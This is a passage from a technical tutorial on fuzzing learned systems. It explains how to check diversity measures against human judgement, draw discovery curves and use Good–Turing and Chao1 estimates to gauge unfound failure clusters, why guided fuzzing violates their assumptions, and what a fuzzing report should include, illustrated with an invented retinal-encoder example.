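People don't agree closely about diversity. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, five trained annotators chose the more diverse of two sets of sentences, and their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o was asked to pick a set, it chose the second one 87% of the time, so the researchers had it score each set instead. Those scores matched the annotators' choices 80.6% of the time, though the check covered only 70 pairs, all well-formed. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), annotators of 100 stories also agreed less about diversity than about quality.

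The choice of embedding model also matters. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) compared several diversity measures with human scores for 200 prompts, each with ten responses. Its own measure, PLDiv, did best on dialogue with every embedding model, and on all the tasks with two recent models. A measure that agrees with human judgements when used with one embedding model may therefore need checking again with another.

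*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared judge models, embeddings and word overlap as measures of diversity and novelty. The measures largely agreed on which writing methods gave more diverse or novel text on average, but agreed much less on which of ten responses to one prompt was the most novel. This suggests that a fuzzer can use such measures more safely to compare whole logs than to decide whether one new failure is a near-duplicate.

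Most of these human judgements concern the variety of stories, sentences and dialogue, but a developer needs to know whether two wrong answers show the same fault. A tester can check a measure against that directly. For example, the tester could draw 50 pairs of failures that share a cluster and 50 pairs that don't, then have two people who can't see the clusters judge whether each pair shows the same fault. If they say yes to 40 of the same-cluster pairs and 5 of the others, the clusters are a reasonable guide to faults. If they say yes to 40 and 30, the clusters probably reflect the subject of the questions, and the number of clusters shouldn't be used to estimate the number of faults.

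## Estimating what remains unfound and reporting the result

A fuzzer can run indefinitely, so the tester has to decide when more testing is no longer worth the cost. A plot of how quickly new kinds of failure appear can help, as can two estimates that ecologists use to count animal species. Both estimates assume that failures are independent, which is rarely true in fuzzing.

### Discovery curves

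A discovery curve plots the number of distinct clusters found so far against the number of tests run. Plotting total failures would be misleading, because a fuzzer can keep the line rising by repeating one failure. To draw the curve, the tester clusters the complete log once, then goes through the tests in order and marks where each cluster first appears. Each run needs its own line because averaging the runs hides sudden jumps.

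When the curve flattens, new clusters have become rare for this fuzzer with these seeds and mutations, but many may still remain. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-decoding library. Just before six hours, the number of distinct paths through the code seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then AFL suddenly found many more, and it ended the week with 5,392. Such jumps can happen when a mutation produces a value that lets the input reach a new part of the program. In one experiment by Klees and colleagues, AFL found no crashes in an image converter for 13 hours but had found 39 after 24 hours.

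The time since the last discovery is an even worse guide. After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had gone 18 minutes without a new path. After 24 hours it had gone only 31 seconds, although new paths had become about ten times rarer. A tester can instead set a minimum rate of discovery in advance. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. For failures, the minimum might be one new cluster per 10,000 tests.

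### The chance of finding a new cluster

Böhme treats fuzzing as a search for species, where each test is an animal that an ecologist catches and each kind of program behaviour is a species. The species caught only once or twice provide the useful information, because common species show up in almost any sample and so reveal little about what it has missed.

The Good–Turing estimate uses the species caught once. If *f*₁ clusters each contain exactly one of *n* independent failures, the chance that the next failure belongs to a new cluster is about

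*f*₁ / *n*.

Suppose a tester picks photographs at random, alters each one once and records 1,000 failures in 40 clusters, six of which contain a single failure. The estimated chance that the next failure will belong to a new cluster is then 6/1,000, or 0.6%. This is because, if the tester removed one failure at random from the log and treated it as the next to arrive, it would belong to a new cluster only if it was one of those six.

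The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Good published it in 1953 in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*.

The tester can convert this estimate into testing time. If the 1,000 failures took 50,000 tests, the tester can expect a new cluster about once every 8,300 tests. Running that many takes 42 seconds for an encoder that runs in 5 milliseconds, but nearly six days for a driving simulation that takes a minute. Because the estimate rests on a count of only six, the true chance could easily be twice as high.

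The clustering method can also distort the estimate. HDBSCAN never forms a cluster from a single failure, so it leaves isolated failures as strays. If the tester drops the strays, *f*₁ is zero, and so is the estimated chance of finding anything new. Counting every stray as a separate cluster probably makes the estimate too high. It would raise the estimate by 5.6 percentage points for the ResNet20 classifier that Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied. Inspecting the strays and deciding which ones belong to existing clusters is better, but still uncertain. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

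### How many clusters remain

The Chao1 estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced, also uses the number of clusters that contain exactly two failures, *f*₂. If the log has *S* clusters, the total is at least about

*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

With three clusters of two failures each, the example gives 40 + 36/6 = 46, so at least six clusters probably remain unfound.

The formula comes from a simple case in which there are *R* rare clusters and each is expected to appear *λ* times in the log. About *R*e^(−*λ*) of them will appear zero times, *R*λe^(−*λ*) once and *R*(*λ*²/2)e^(−*λ*) twice. Squaring the number that appear once and dividing by double the number that appear twice gives *R*e^(−*λ*), which is the number missing. If some clusters are much rarer than others, more will be missing than the formula gives, so the result is a lower bound.

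When no cluster contains exactly two failures, the added term becomes *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2, which would give an estimate of 55 clusters in the example. The estimate would be 58 with one such cluster and 44.5 with four, so moving one or two failures between clusters can change the result considerably.

Both estimates here depend on only 12 failures, six alone in their clusters and six in clusters of two, so a person can check them all. This check matters because an invalid input or a random error is likely to look unlike anything else in the log and so end up in its own cluster. If two of the six single failures turn out to be invalid, 38 clusters remain and the estimated total falls from 46 to about 41.

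Böhme also gives a formula for how many clusters a longer run would find. If *f*₀ is the estimated number of missing clusters, *m* more failures should reveal about

*f*₀ × [1 − (1 − *f*₁/(*n* × *f*₀ + *f*₁))^*m*]

new ones. Another 1,000 failures would reveal about four of the six. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond twice the size of the original sample.

### Why fuzzing breaks the assumptions

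Both estimates assume that each failure is drawn independently and that the probability of each kind of failure stays constant. Fuzzing usually violates both assumptions, because it creates new inputs by mutating earlier ones and adjusts its search based on earlier results.

Suppose a fuzzer finds an image of a striped shirt that overcharges electrode 90, the only failure in its cluster. If the fuzzer keeps the image as a seed, the next hundred mutants may all join that cluster. The number of single-failure clusters then falls from six to five, and the estimated chance of a new cluster falls to about 0.5%, although the mutants provide no evidence about other faults. Deleting near-duplicates from the log before calculating the estimate makes it too high. If only one failure is left in each cluster, the estimated chance of a new cluster is 100%.

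A search that learns also changes the chance of finding each kind of failure. For example, CureFuzz, by He and colleagues, keeps retraining its novelty network. A crash that was very unlikely at the start may become likely after the fuzzer has found a good seed. A black-box fuzzer guided by outputs has this bias. When Böhme writes that black-box fuzzers don't have it, he means fuzzers that ignore the results of earlier tests.

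*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects such estimates for fuzzing because the tests aren't independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. Böhme's results are more encouraging, but his estimates have large errors early in a run. He ran AFL ten times on each of six programs and used Chao1 to estimate how many paths it could eventually reach. The table's estimated totals are calculated from his printed averages.

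| Program | Paths found by 6 hours | Estimated total at 6 hours | Paths found by 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 2,650 | 2,665 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,340 | 2,623 |
| openssl | 1,041 | 1,210 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,568 |
| wireshark | 427 | 436 | 456 |

For four programs, AFL had found more paths by 100 hours than the total estimated at 6 hours. The same was true of libxml2 by 800 hours, when AFL had found an average of 10,846. The estimates are lower bounds, so they can fall below the true total, but a tester who treated one as the total would have stopped too early. For ffmpeg, the estimate was probably about 30% too high even for a lower bound, since AFL had almost stopped finding new paths by 48 hours. The estimates generally improved as the runs went on and the search changed less.

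### Corrections for a search that adapts

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the ordinary estimates substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer uses feedback. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. They proposed two kinds of correction:

- Reset counts single discoveries only from the point when a recent seed joined the pool, because the chances stay the same between one new seed and the next.
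- Mean Local keeps a separate count for each seed, makes an estimate for each, and averages them according to how likely the fuzzer is to choose each seed.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both on eight ordinary programs, with twenty 24-hour runs per program. They compared each estimate with how often further tests reached new code. They also tried a version of Mean Local that counts all pieces of code that first appeared in the same test as one discovery. The table converts their logarithmic errors into ratios.

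| Correction | Typical error | Range across programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2,600 times too low | 100 to 195,000 times too low |
| Mean Local | 70 times too high | 13 to 740 times too high |
| Mean Local, grouped discoveries | 33 times too high | 2 to 680 times too high |

Reset is dangerous because it can make a barely tested system look safe. Part of the error may come from the formula, which as printed divides the recent discoveries by all the tests in the run. Mean Local errs on the side of caution, but it could keep a tester working far longer than necessary. One cause of its error is that it treats each new seed the fuzzer hasn't yet used as having a high chance of a discovery. None of the eight programs was a learned model, and the discoveries were new code rather than new clusters of failures.

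A newer proposal is to trust the estimates once the number of species seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this rule but don't yet report results. They will compare guided runs with unguided runs from the same seeds, and use artificial programs in which the true total is known.

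A tester can set aside some of the budget for the unguided comparison, choosing starting seeds at random and altering each one without using earlier results. The Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates suit these tests much better than guided ones, though they cover only the failures that this simpler search could find.

### Counting each seed's descendants once

A partial remedy for guided runs is to count each original seed and all its descendants as one observation. A cluster whose failures all descend from the same original seed then counts as seen once, however many failures it contains. None of the studies above tested this remedy. It resembles Mean Local, except that Mean Local also keeps a separate count for every mutant that becomes a seed. Böhme describes the underlying statistical model, in which an ecologist records which species are in each trap but not how many animals of each.

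Suppose a guided fuzzer also found 1,000 failures in 40 clusters, starting from 50 photographs. Fourteen clusters come from one photograph each, and seven come from exactly two. The Chao formula estimates a total of 40 + 14²/(2 × 7) = 54 clusters, compared with 46 when every failure was counted separately.

To estimate the chance that another photograph would reveal a new cluster, the tester counts the photographs that produced at least one cluster no other photograph did. If the 14 clusters come from ten photographs, the chance is 10/50, or 20%. Dividing the 14 clusters by 50 would instead give the expected number of new clusters per photograph, which can exceed 1. Lee and Böhme illustrate the difference with an imaginary program in which one test enters a long, unexplored branch. The ordinary estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Counting the tests that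 contain a discovery made by no other test raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.03. In their experiments without feedback, this method's median error was about one-fifth of the ordinary method's.

The remedy works best if the tester chooses the seed photographs at random, runs the same number of tests on each, and records coverage separately for each. If the fuzzer gives more tests to the most productive photographs, the observations again depend on one another. The result also estimates what more photographs would add, and gives little information about what more tests on the same 50 would find.

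A tester can also treat each whole run as one observation. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models fuzzing as a chain in which each input depends on the one before, and repeats the entire process to get independent results. Its main measure is the share of tests that fail, but a tester could also count how many runs found each cluster. Five runs would give only a rough estimate.

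### What no estimate covers

Every estimate applies only to failures the fuzzer could produce. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about ordinary programs, where a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. If a prosthesis encoder fails only under flickering light, a fuzzer that rotates and blurs single photographs will never find the fault, and the number of single-failure clusters won't indicate that it exists.

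The estimates also exclude failures that the rule doesn't name, such as safe stimulation that shows the patient nothing.

The number of missing clusters also does not measure their severity. For a safety limit, the tester may want to know how much worse a violation could be than the worst one found. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* applies extreme value statistics to a similar question about information leaks in Java libraries.

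### A reporting checklist

A reader can judge a fuzzing result only if the report describes both the search and the failures. The table gives an invented example for a retinal encoder, using the guided run above.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure rule | Raw output exceeds any of four limits: pulse timing, charge per electrode, total current or number of active electrodes; thresholds attached |
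| Seeds | 50 photographs drawn at random from 10,000 street and indoor scenes; none failed before mutation |
| Mutations | Rotation up to 10 degrees, blur, and brightness changes up to 30%; at most one rotation per chain |
| Guidance | VO-KMVP with ten bins from 0 to 2; separate coverage record for each photograph |
| Budget | 200 tests per photograph, or 10,000 tests per run |
| Repetitions | Five runs with different random numbers, 50,000 tests in all |
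| Raw count | 1,000 failures, between 171 and 236 per run |
| Clusters and settings | 40 clusters from the pooled failures. UMAP used 15 neighbours and 10 dimensions. HDBSCAN, with a minimum of two failures per cluster, gave 34 clusters and 20 strays; two readers added 14 strays to existing clusters and made six new clusters from the rest |
| Input diversity | Vendi score of 9, averaged over five samples of 200 failures; 200 mutants of one photograph scored 1.3 and 200 unrelated photographs scored 21 |
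| Output diversity | Effective number of 12 kinds, labelled by the limit and electrode with the largest excess; same samples |
| Largest cluster | 310 failures (31%), all long pulses at high frequencies |
| Estimate of what remains | At least 54 clusters in total, counting by original photograph; method untested for guided fuzzing |
| Examples | For each cluster, a typical failure and the most severe one, with the original photograph, the mutations and the full output |

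The choice of seeds and time budget can decide the result of a fuzzing comparison. In one of the programs that Klees and colleagues tested, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes with an empty file as the seed. With a small set of ordinary seeds it found 24, about the same as AFL. On the same program with non-empty seeds, AFL was significantly ahead after six hours, but AFLFast had overtaken it by 24 hours.

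The number of clusters can depend on the clustering settings, so the tester should recluster the failures with a few other reasonable settings and report the range of counts. If the count varies from 25 to 70, a single count of 54 means very little. Example failures from the clusters let a reader check whether the clusters make sense and give a developer something to reproduce.
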